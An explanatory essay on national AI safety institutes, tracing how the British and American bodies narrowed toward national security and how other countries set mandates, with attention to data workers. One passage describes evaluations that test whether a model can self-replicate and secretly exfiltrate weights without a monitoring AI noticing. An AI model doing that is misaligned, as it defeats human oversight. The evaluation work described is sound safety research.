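# Whose safety should national AI safety institutes serve? Domestic security, global harms and the workers who make AI

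## What is a national AI safety institute, and what does its mandate settle?

A national AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Britain and the United States established the first two in November 2023, and governments in Europe, Asia and North America have since set up others. Their staff work mainly on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, and try to find out what they can do, how they go wrong and how well their safeguards work. Few of the institutes can give companies binding orders.

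The British and American AI safety bodies now focus mainly on national security. Some critics want such bodies to also consider the safety of people abroad, including the workers who label data and moderate content for AI companies. Much of this disagreement is about the institute's mandate, meaning the tasks, powers and limits that a government sets for a public body by law or ministerial decision.

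### Origins at Bletchley Park

The British institute grew out of a smaller taskforce on foundation models, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). On 26 October, the prime minister announced that a permanent AI Safety Institute would replace it, according to a letter from the science secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute launched on 2 November, the last day of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park.

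Before the Bletchley summit, companies had only briefed officials on the risks of their own models. At the summit, the companies present committed to independent testing, which Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) count as a significant step towards openness in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*. The UK government said in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that developers should not be "marking their own homework".

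Other governments followed so quickly that people spoke of a "Bletchley effect". Japan founded its institute in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre, and the European Union gave it to its new AI Office. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in an international network.

### What the institutes do

Evaluation is the largest part of the work. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might give a model a series of hacking problems and record which ones it solves, or try different tricks to get past the safeguards that should make it refuse a dangerous request. By May 2024, the British institute had tested how useful models were for cyberattacks, how much expert knowledge of chemistry and biology they had, how well they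 could carry out a series of actions without supervision, and how well they resisted users' attempts to break their safeguards.

More recently, the British body, now called the AI Security Institute, compared models that anyone can download with closed models that companies keep on their own servers. On hacking tasks, two recent downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Officials can use it to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare before similar capabilities can be downloaded, after which a model's maker can no longer withdraw it.

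The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), acknowledged limits to what such tests can establish. Evaluations might miss the upper limit of a model's abilities. The institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

Besides testing models, the institutes do their own research. Some of it aims to improve the tests, since testers can easily underestimate what a model can do. Other research covers methods such as the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The developer would have to support this argument with evidence.

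The institutes also give guidance on standards, and they vary more in this task. A standard is a common, repeatable rule for doing something, such as measuring a risk. The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and in 2024 drafted guidelines on how developers should manage the risk of misuse. Japan's institute compared the country's guidelines for business, point by point, with an American framework. Britain left standard-setting to a separate hub led by the Alan Turing Institute, but the spread of the British institute's testing software, Inspect, may matter as much. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect.

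The institutes also pass information between parties that would otherwise not share it. Competition law and trade secrets limit what AI firms can tell one another, and firms lacked a clear channel for telling governments. The British founding paper proposed the institute as a trusted go-between, and said the public should also have a way to report harms from AI systems already in use.

### The power they lack

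*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, draws a useful comparison with the American car-safety agency. That agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. A typical AI safety institute also runs tests, but only on models that developers have agreed to share, and it has no authority to impose requirements.

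Britain's founding paper said the institute "is not a regulator", and three years later it still was not. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI law, including the absence of compulsory incident reporting and of statutory powers to see models and halt their deployment. The committee observes that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company assess it differently. Ministers have preferred to leave regulation to other bodies. According to a parliamentary answer of April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, while the institute builds the evidence.

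The EU's AI Office can request information from model providers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act, as *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) explains. If a company refuses to show a model, the AI Office can start a legal process, whereas the British institute can ask again or ask a minister to ask.

Whether the lack of power is a weakness is debatable. Araujo and colleagues thought it had helped, because an institute without regulatory duties could stay small, avoid political quarrels and hire researchers who might not have joined a regulator. They also suspected that companies cooperated partly because they feared stricter rules otherwise. That arrangement works only while the threat is credible and nobody else presses the companies to act differently. In the autumn of 2026, the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the British testers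 until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that access returned after 17 days. British law gave the institute no power to demand access in the meantime.

### The "first wave" study, two years on

The study by Araujo and colleagues remains the standard account of the early institutes. It grouped the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave". Each was a technical body inside government with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and little else, and none could regulate. The study sorted their work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluation a part of all three. Critics objected to the institutes' narrow focus even before the turn to national security. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) relates their complaints that this focus pushed other harms from AI aside, that the institutes duplicated existing bodies, and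 that they were too close to the companies they tested.

The description is still right that evaluation is the core of the work in Britain and that neither the British nor the American body has gained the power to compel. But both have since dropped "safety" from their names. According to the study, the institutes faced little political friction, which is hard to say of an American centre that lost one director within days of hiring him in April 2026, saw his successor resign within months, and has stopped publishing its research. The study's overview also needs correcting on the British budget, which it gives as £100 million until 2030. The founding paper promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, and the Associated Press now reports that the United States spends $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what Britain spends.

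### The parts of a mandate

A mandate answers several questions at once, and each answer shapes what the staff do on an ordinary working day.

An institute's mandate settles which risks it evaluates. The British founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the risks to evaluate, alongside weapons and loss of control. In February 2025 a minister told the Commons that the institute's work does not centre on deciding what counts as bias, and that other parts of the department handled it (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). Suppose a company lends the institute an unreleased model for a week. Under the 2025 wording, the testers will spend that week on cyberattacks and pathogens. Checking whether the model marks down job applicants with foreign names will fall to another team, which may not have access to the model.

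In 2023 the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", and the founding paper mentioned sharing results with other countries where a model would be deployed. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes the institute's current work as a way to keep British people protected. That work includes planning for incidents caused by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). The wording affects whom officials warn when a test finds something alarming. An official working for "humanity" has a reason to warn a foreign health ministry, while one working for British security may have a reason to wait.

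**What powers?** Testers who depend on goodwill have to plan their work around what companies, and the companies' own government, will let them see, as the 17 days of 2026 showed. They also have some reason to word critical findings carefully, although nothing published shows that the British institute has softened one.

An institute's parent ministry can shape its work. The American institute was set up in a standards agency and, like other such agencies, produced guidelines in its early days. Japan's is in an agency for promoting information technology, under the economy ministry, and one of its aims is a stronger business environment. The parent can also change without any change in the law. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff of the American centre, still formally part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics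 fear that the centre's findings will be altered or muted, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money. The British institute's website still describes it as part of the old science department, but the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows that by September 2026 the AI minister sat in both the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department.

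An institute's budget determines whether it can examine models at all, and how many it can examine when several are released in the same month. Japan's institute announced early on that it would do no research and development and would use tests designed by others. Even the well-funded British institute pays less than the companies it recruits from.

Ministers can revise most of these answers quickly. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House of Representatives committee approved a bill in June 2026 to put the American centre into law, so the centre had no statute of its own at that point. In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help build up a private testing industry, and they accept that even this modest addition would need a political decision to widen its mandate.

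### Three meanings of "global concerns"

People who ask an institute to take up global concerns can mean different things. A cross-border risk is a danger from AI that could affect people in many countries at once, such as a large cyberattack or a loss of human control over an AI system. Harm in use falls on people who use a finished AI system or have it used on them. For example, a chatbot might give people abroad bad medical advice in a language its developer hardly tested. Harm in production falls on people whose work or resources go into making the system.

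That last category needs some explanation, because people may not think of AI as having a supply chain, as a phone or a shirt does. Mines supply metals, factories turn them into chips, and data centres run the chips on local electricity and water. AI also depends on data workers, who outline pedestrians in street photographs so that a model can learn to recognise them. They write sample answers for chatbots to imitate, rate one answer against another, and look through violent or sexual material so that a filter can learn to block it. AI developers often buy this work from contractors, who may use further contractors or online platforms, so a developer may not know what the workers earned, and the workers may never learn whose model they worked on. Many of them live in countries with lower wages than the developer's own.

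A government can work on cross-border risk without caring about foreigners. An attack that begins abroad can shut down a hospital at home, and a test that detects the danger would also help anyone abroad who hears of the result, even if the institute's mandate doesn't mention them. Domestic and foreign interests overlap much less for harm in use. A developer that corrects a bias because British testers found it may also correct it for customers elsewhere, but British testers have little reason to try the model in Amharic or Tagalog. The interests barely overlap for harm in production, since better conditions for a data worker abroad do not make anyone in Britain noticeably safer from attack.

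The institutes work by testing models, which also directs them towards harms in use. A test can reveal some of these harms, provided the testers know the language and the setting, but it can hardly reveal harms in production. Two models could give identical answers even if one company paid its data workers properly and the other cheated them. To tell the difference, somebody has to read contracts and talk to workers, which is closer to a labour inspector's job than a computer scientist's.

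The paper setting out Britain's original mandate defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether to individuals or globally, including psychological and economic harms. This definition, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, easily covers harm from the use of AI abroad. It covers harm from producing AI only if "harms from AI" includes production, and none of the paper's proposed tests and projects suggests that it does. The paper mentions supply chains in its definition of AI security, as a weak point that attackers might exploit, and training data as something to check for bias. It doesn't mention the people who prepare that data, probably because the drafters thought of AI as a finished product. Bias was moved from the centre of the institute's work by a minister's statement in Parliament, whereas data workers had never been included in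 that work.

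## How did the British and American institutes come to centre on national security?

National security was part of the British institute's work from the beginning. In the founding paper of November 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. It promised that the institute would draw on experts in defence and security. The mandate also covered a good deal else, but the British and American governments have since cut back much of their institutes' other work.

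### The British texts of 2023 and 2025

The 2023 paper set four areas for the institute's first evaluations. Testers would check whether models could help people do deliberate harm, for example through cybercrime, weapons or large disinformation campaigns. They would study how easily an attacker could defeat a model's safeguards. They would look for abilities that might lead people to lose control of a model, such as deceiving its human operators or copying itself. And they would examine "societal impacts", which covered psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and effects on democracy and public trust.

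The department's research plans were similarly broad. Staff might develop ways to check training data for bias, or to weaken the "filter bubble" that forms when a personalised assistant mostly shows users views they agree with. The department also suggested a panel of experts from different parts of the world to help assess risks. It expected the institute's priorities to expand as the institute grew.

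Peter Kyle, science secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, narrowed the British institute's focus. On 14 February 2025, he announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, he explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

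The 2023 list had included weapons and cyberattacks but not fraud or child sexual abuse. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes that "threaten to harm our citizens". He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the public could download them.

Kyle also named the institute's partners in defence and security, including the defence ministry's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. In 2023 the department had promised such cooperation only in general terms. Kyle described these partnerships as continuing, so some probably predate the renaming, though the February 2025 press release, which the defence trade body ADS reprinted as *UK AI Security Institute established*, mentions a "deepening partnership" with the national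 security community.

Kyle said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, because his department was dealing with them in other ways. He pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination in AI, and to the department's work on AI assurance, which checks whether AI systems can be trusted. He did not say whether the people running these programmes would share the institute's early access to models.

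Only one of the two tasks that Kyle gave up had been on the institute's list. The other, freedom of speech, had never been on it, although the 2023 paper covers disinformation and persuasion, which a critic might regard as policing speech. Kyle did not mention privacy, democracy or trust in institutions, all of which had been on the list.

### What survived the renaming

Early coverage overstated the change. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the institute had stopped watching societal risks and no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control. Kyle's letter, which came later, ends by raising the danger of losing control. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks will come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

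Some of the societal work continued too. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) dates to 6 May 2025, has six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (knowledge that can serve medicine or weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Human influence covers manipulation and deception by AI, which were listed among the societal impacts in 2023. Societal resilience concerns the effects of frontier systems as their use spreads through the economy. None of the six is about bias, discrimination or privacy.

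The tests themselves give a better idea of whom this work protects. For autonomous systems, researchers built 50 tasks to measure the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. One task gives the model a legitimate job and tests whether it can also smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without a second AI noticing. The result would matter in any country. For criminal misuse, staff wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, put them to several models in varied wording, and had another model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or refusal. They planned this work around crimes that could harm British citizens, although a fraudster abroad can use the same replies against anyone.

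Staff choose which risks to study by asking whether each one could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government research body is the right one to deal with it. A recruitment tool that marks down foreign names would probably fail the test about advanced AI, since much simpler software can do the same.

### Which department is in charge?

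Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the science department within days. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet of 22 July, assigns the institute to that ministry, which coordinates the work of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in public services moved with it.

The institute's website still names the old science department, even on the page it posted on 30 November for its directors' letter to the prime minister, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). That label is almost certainly out of date. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reports a government letter to MPs confirming that the Cabinet Office is responsible for overall AI strategy, while the business department keeps some AI policy, including growth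 and infrastructure. Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) places the institute under a "new Number 10 unit", meaning the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That office combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office, so the two reports differ mostly in the labels they use.

The move may give the institute more influence. Ball recalls that the Government Digital Service, which put public services online, did well in its early years because the Cabinet Office could force reluctant ministries to cooperate. The effect on the work that Kyle had left with the science department is less clear. The fact sheet lists no new department for research on fairness or for AI assurance. MLex reported that a few policy areas still had no settled department more than seven weeks after the break-up.

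The AI Security Institute has no statute of its own, so Kyle could narrow its mandate with just a speech and a letter, and another minister could widen it as easily. Its resources are more stable. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and employs more than 100 technical staff.

### The measures and the warning of autumn 2026

The security measures the Cabinet Office announced on 12 October 2026 mainly concerned defence at home. In two pilot schemes, frontier AI had helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems, and the government would extend the programme. Ministers would also explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and related rules to address loss of control over AI. They were considering how organisations should report serious AI incidents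 and near misses. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech on the same day that his "non-negotiable priority" was the safety of the British public. But Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, acknowledged that no country could isolate itself while companies distributed increasingly capable models openly. He expected the institute to help shape a shared understanding of technical standards.

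By the end of November the institute's directors were warning of a larger risk, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell reached this conclusion, with high uncertainty, in a four-page letter to Burnham on 29 November, which the prime minister's office published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham read that passage aloud to a committee of MPs, and an MP who questioned him posted the transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also read a passage reporting that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development. The directors were highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement.

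A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), adds a third passage, in which the directors warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The report also attributes to the letter a remark that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham makes that remark himself, after he has finished quoting. The directors' wording in the passages he read is more cautious.

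Loss of control was on the institute's list in 2023, stayed there after the renaming, and is now the subject of its most prominent warning. The House of Lords Library notes that in October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, also named autonomous AI that evades human oversight as a potential future risk. In this case the security mandate covers a risk that crosses borders. Burnham, who wants an agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, called the institute "a global asset".

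### From American safety institute to centre for innovation

The American institute began with less emphasis on secrecy and espionage. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) explains that the Commerce Department created it in November 2023 to support duties President Joe Biden had given the department in an executive order the month before. It was housed in the department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (May 2024) lists the institute's aims as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading safe practices, and supporting institutions and coordination around AI safety. Raimondo also announced that the United States would help bring the world's safety institutes together in a network.

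Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office in January 2025, but the institute kept its old name for some months. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that censorship and regulation had been used for too long "under the guise of national security". Even so, most of the tasks he gave the centre were about national security.

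The centre would still help companies develop voluntary standards and would still make voluntary agreements to test their models. The tests would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That phrase may leave out loss of control, which Kyle had deliberately kept in the British mandate four months earlier. The centre would coordinate its evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies.

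Lutnick also gave the centre new tasks. It was to compare the capabilities of American AI with those of adversaries' systems, assess how widely people were adopting foreign AI, and report on the state of international competition. It would also examine adversaries' systems for malign foreign influence and for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system or change what it does. The centre would thus treat AI from certain countries as a danger partly because of where it comes from. These checks may well benefit Americans who use foreign models, but they give no equivalent protection to foreigners who use American ones.

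Lutnick also told the centre to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. These are odd tasks for a body that tests products for danger, because they require it to take sides in arguments over how other countries should protect their people. If a country required AI companies to check working conditions at the firms that label their data, an official could reasonably read Lutnick's statement as an instruction to oppose that law, although the statement does not mention laws of this kind.

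### The House bill

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put the American centre into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. It then still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Roll Call reported that both Obernolte and the committee's chairman expected to revisit the funding before a vote on the House floor.

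The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the Commerce Department establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. The center's director could make agreements with companies to test their systems for risks to national or economic security, and these tests could be classified. The director would also have to define within 180 days which systems the centre covers, based on whether they have implications for national or economic security.

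The bill would give the centre no power to make or enforce rules. Anything a company gave the director would stay out of public view unless the company consented, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. This might persuade companies to share more, but if a company's documents revealed a danger, a state regulator could not act on the centre's copy.

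The bill would let the director share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries that American law treats as adversaries. The listed duties do not include resisting foreign regulation, although the bill would not forbid it. The table compares the aims NIST summarised in 2024 with Lutnick's statement and the bill.

| Task | Aims of May 2024 | Statement of June 2025 | House bill of June 2026 |
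|---|---|---|---|
| Testing methods and voluntary guidance | Included | Included | Included |
| Cooperation with institutes abroad | Included | Not listed | Allowed, except with adversaries |
| Comparison of American and adversaries' AI | Not listed | Included | Included |
| Checks for foreign interference through AI | Not listed | Included | Included |
| Resistance to foreign regulation | Not listed | Included | Not listed |
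| Working conditions in AI supply chains | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The new statute would stop a minister from abolishing the centre, but it would expire five years after enactment, so Congress would have to decide the centre's future again in the early 2030s.

### Money, secrecy and the White House

Reported figures for the American centre's budget differ partly because they measure different things. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. Another reported figure, $55 million, matches neither the appropriation nor the bill and may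 include AI work elsewhere in NIST.

In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If Congress passed the June version of H.R. 9363, the centre would have its fourth name since 2023.

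The change of name probably matters less to people outside the United States than the halt in publication. A health ministry or a university anywhere can use a published test result without asking the US government. Members of Congress began to ask in August why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on AI systems, and the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The reason for the halt is unknown. Passing the bill would not necessarily end it, because the director could still choose whether to publish evaluations. CBS News (2026) also reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finalised in August.

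The evidence for the centre's informal line to the White House is weaker, because it comes from two anonymous former officials. Officially, the head of NIST runs the centre as acting director. If the two officials are right, the American and British bodies have both moved closer to their heads of government within a few months of each other. But Burnham announced the British move publicly, and the Cabinet Office published an account of it.

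### Why did the mandates change?

In the United States, the change of government explains most of the shift. According to each administration's own statements, NIST set up the institute "at President Biden's direction" and Lutnick reformed it "under the direction of President Trump". Lutnick also said that he disliked regulation and wanted to help American companies compete, so there is little need to look for a hidden motive.

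The change of government explains less in Britain. A Conservative government wrote the broad mandate and a Labour one narrowed it, but Labour had by then been in office for seven months, and Kyle's letter does not present the decision as a break with the Conservatives. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute under both governments, told the press that its focus had been on security "from the start". The founding paper supports him on weapons and cyberattacks, but not on bias and discrimination, which the department had included among the first things to evaluate. When Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in 2026, he brought the institute closer to his own office and kept its name.

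Kyle's stated reason was that AI had become more capable, with a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. Later events fit that concern. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. But those attacks came too late to explain a decision made in February 2025, and rising capabilities are a better reason for adding security work than for ending work on bias. A fixed budget might have forced a choice between the two, but Kyle did not argue that the institute was short of money or staff. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and gave no evidence of those expectations.

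Relations with Washington may explain the part of the decision that Kyle's reasons do not. Meyer thought that Britain appeared to be aligning itself with Trump. In the same week, Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Kyle presented the renaming as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", which resembled Vance's message. His letter also took freedom of speech away from the institute, which had never had it as a task. There was no administrative reason to do this, but there might have been a diplomatic one, since complaints about censorship were common in Trump's circle. All of this is inference. Britain acted four months before Lutnick did, so it cannot have been copying the American centre, although it may have anticipated what Washington would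 like.

The case that Britain made the change to gain access to companies is weaker still. The government announced the new name at the same time as an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using its models in public services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in the press release to keep working with the institute. No published document connects the two decisions, and companies had already agreed to give the institute access when its mandate was broad. Security work may still make access easier, because a government can offer a company expertise on weapons that it lacks and cannot easily buy. Washington's influence over access only became obvious later. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relays a Financial Times report from September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British testers. At the time,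 the White House was asking companies to wait for American reviews. Under those conditions, a British minister would have good reason to avoid a mandate that irritated the American government, whatever Kyle's motives had been.

### Labour was never in the mandate

The British founding paper had already left out data workers, so the turn to security took nothing away from them. Apart from a reference to supply chains as a weak point for attackers, only two passages come close to the subject. In the foreword, the science secretary of the time warned that AI could change labour markets very quickly, but she meant the jobs of people who might use AI or lose work to it. A list of possible research topics also includes the effects of "human curation", meaning people selecting and sorting material. The term describes much data work, but the department was interested in how curation affects a model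 and did not propose to study how it affects the people who do it.

Neither the American aims of 2024, as NIST summarised them, nor Lutnick's statement contains anything closer. H.R. 9363 mentions supply chains once among its security duties, in a list of ways to attack an AI system. At the same committee session in June 2026, members considered a separate bill on measuring the energy and water that data centres use. Luz Rivas, a Democrat from California, had planned an amendment to help NIST understand the effects on surrounding communities. She did not offer it, and said the Republican majority had threatened to pull the bill if she did. Her amendment concerned harm from making and running AI, but the people it considered were in the United States.

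Campaigners can therefore ask ministers to restore the institute's work on bias, but for data workers they have to make the case for a new task. Narayan's speech of October 2026 offers them a precedent from British history. He recalled that laws did little for the children working in the country's textile mills until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that when technology changes the balance of power, government must protect "those who bear the costs". He applied this principle to the British public and their jobs.

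## Do other countries give their institutes a wider task?

Some do, at least officially. Australia's institute monitors how AI affects families and businesses, and the European Union's AI Office enforces a law that covers fundamental rights as well as security. But most governments set up their institutes to protect their own people, and none is known to have told its institute to look into the treatment of data workers abroad.

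The table compares nine bodies. The Australian and Canadian entries come from those governments' own documents. Most of the information on Japan and Singapore comes from Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, an overview written before February 2025 that may leave out parts of a mandate. A dash marks a point the overview does not cover. The table does not include China, which does not belong to the Network.

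| Body | Date | Parent | Legal powers | Risks named | Workers, bias or people abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | November 2025 (announced) | Industry department | None | Risks from new AI capabilities, harms from AI in use | Workers' rights and discrimination, as areas of existing Australian law |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation department | None | Disinformation, cyberattacks, election interference, fraud, loss of human oversight | Not mentioned |
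| Japan | February 2024 | Agency under the economy ministry | None | Social impact, disinformation, cybersecurity | Not listed |
| South Korea | May 2024 (announced) | State research institute under the science ministry | None | – | – |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | None | Unsafe or unreliable generative AI | Safety needs of South-East Asia |
| France | January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat | None | – | – |
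| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Investigations, corrective measures, fines | Systemic risks from general-purpose models | Bias, through fundamental rights |
| India | January 2025 (announced) | Electronics and IT ministry | None | – | – |
| Kenya | No institute; in the Network since 2024 | Special envoy for technology | None | Unreliable or poorly understood AI | Not listed |

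### Canada, the Asian institutes and France

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute with C$50 million over five years. In *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the government promised to protect Canadians and gave disinformation campaigns, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as examples of misuse. The institute's website adds impersonation, fraud and systems that may "hinder human oversight". Neither text mentions bias or working conditions. A senior official told The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, that Ottawa was still deciding which risks the institute would test for and whether to ask for models before their release.

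In the English press release, Champagne calls the body the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security", three months before Britain adopted the word "security". This is probably a translation error, since the French *sécurité* means both safety and security. Canada has since used "security" deliberately in its dealings with Britain, as in the title of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

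The Canadian institute leaves researchers some freedom in what they study. The National Research Council runs projects on government priorities such as cybersecurity, while a separate research organisation, CIFAR, funds Canadian and foreign experts to study AI safety. A scholar could ask CIFAR for money to study the treatment of people who prepare training data, but the reviewers would first have to agree that this is a question of AI safety, and nothing in the founding texts encourages them to.

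Japan's institute has a broad list of topics, including data governance and the social impact of AI. According to Digital Watch, many of its members, including some of its leaders, work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry. This brings in people who know current systems well, but it would be awkward if the institute ever had to examine how their employers treat contractors.

Singapore's government made its Digital Trust Centre the country's AI safety institute. The centre had held a $50 million grant since October 2022, before any country had such an institute. It works on testing generative AI and making its output more reliable. Singapore also led the launch of a guide to AI governance and ethics for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, so it has considered people beyond its borders, mostly as users of AI.

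South Korea announced its institute at the Seoul summit, and France and India announced theirs early in 2025. The argument for an Indian institute had been largely commercial. In June 2024, Mohanty and Bharadwaj expected companies to support one because a national testing capacity could "counteract burdensome regulation" and help Indian products meet the rules of foreign markets. They did not mention India's data workers. A year later, the American commerce secretary also called foreign regulation "burdensome" when he told his own centre to resist it.

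### Australia and its unions

Australian ministers Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton announced their country's institute on 25 November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, they promised it the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", including legal standards of fairness and transparency.

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) welcomed the news the same day. In *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* (2025), it called the institute a critical step towards a "pro-worker, pro-jobs and pro-growth" use of AI. It complained that developers and users of AI had already taken working people's content, disrupted their jobs and breached their rights. Its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, was pleased that the institute would be able to hold developers to Australian law, which he thought crucial because they often build their models overseas.

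Officials in the industry department were planning something weaker. In a February 2026 briefing, later released under freedom of information law, they told ministers that the institute would be a branch of the department that "is not a compliance or enforcement body, has no statutory powers" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026)). It would have A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. The National AI Centre, another government body, would pass most of the institute's findings on to businesses and the public.

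The ministers' promise and the officials' plan are compatible if "capability" means only the technical skill to check whether a company obeys the law. Suppose the institute's testers found that a recruitment tool discriminated against older applicants. They could give the evidence to the regulator responsible for discrimination, and a team in the institute would track whether that regulator acted. This is useful work, and the officials wanted it to "help ensure no risks or harms are overlooked". But the institute could not order the company to change the tool. The unions may have expected it to have that power when they praised its capacity to hold developers accountable.

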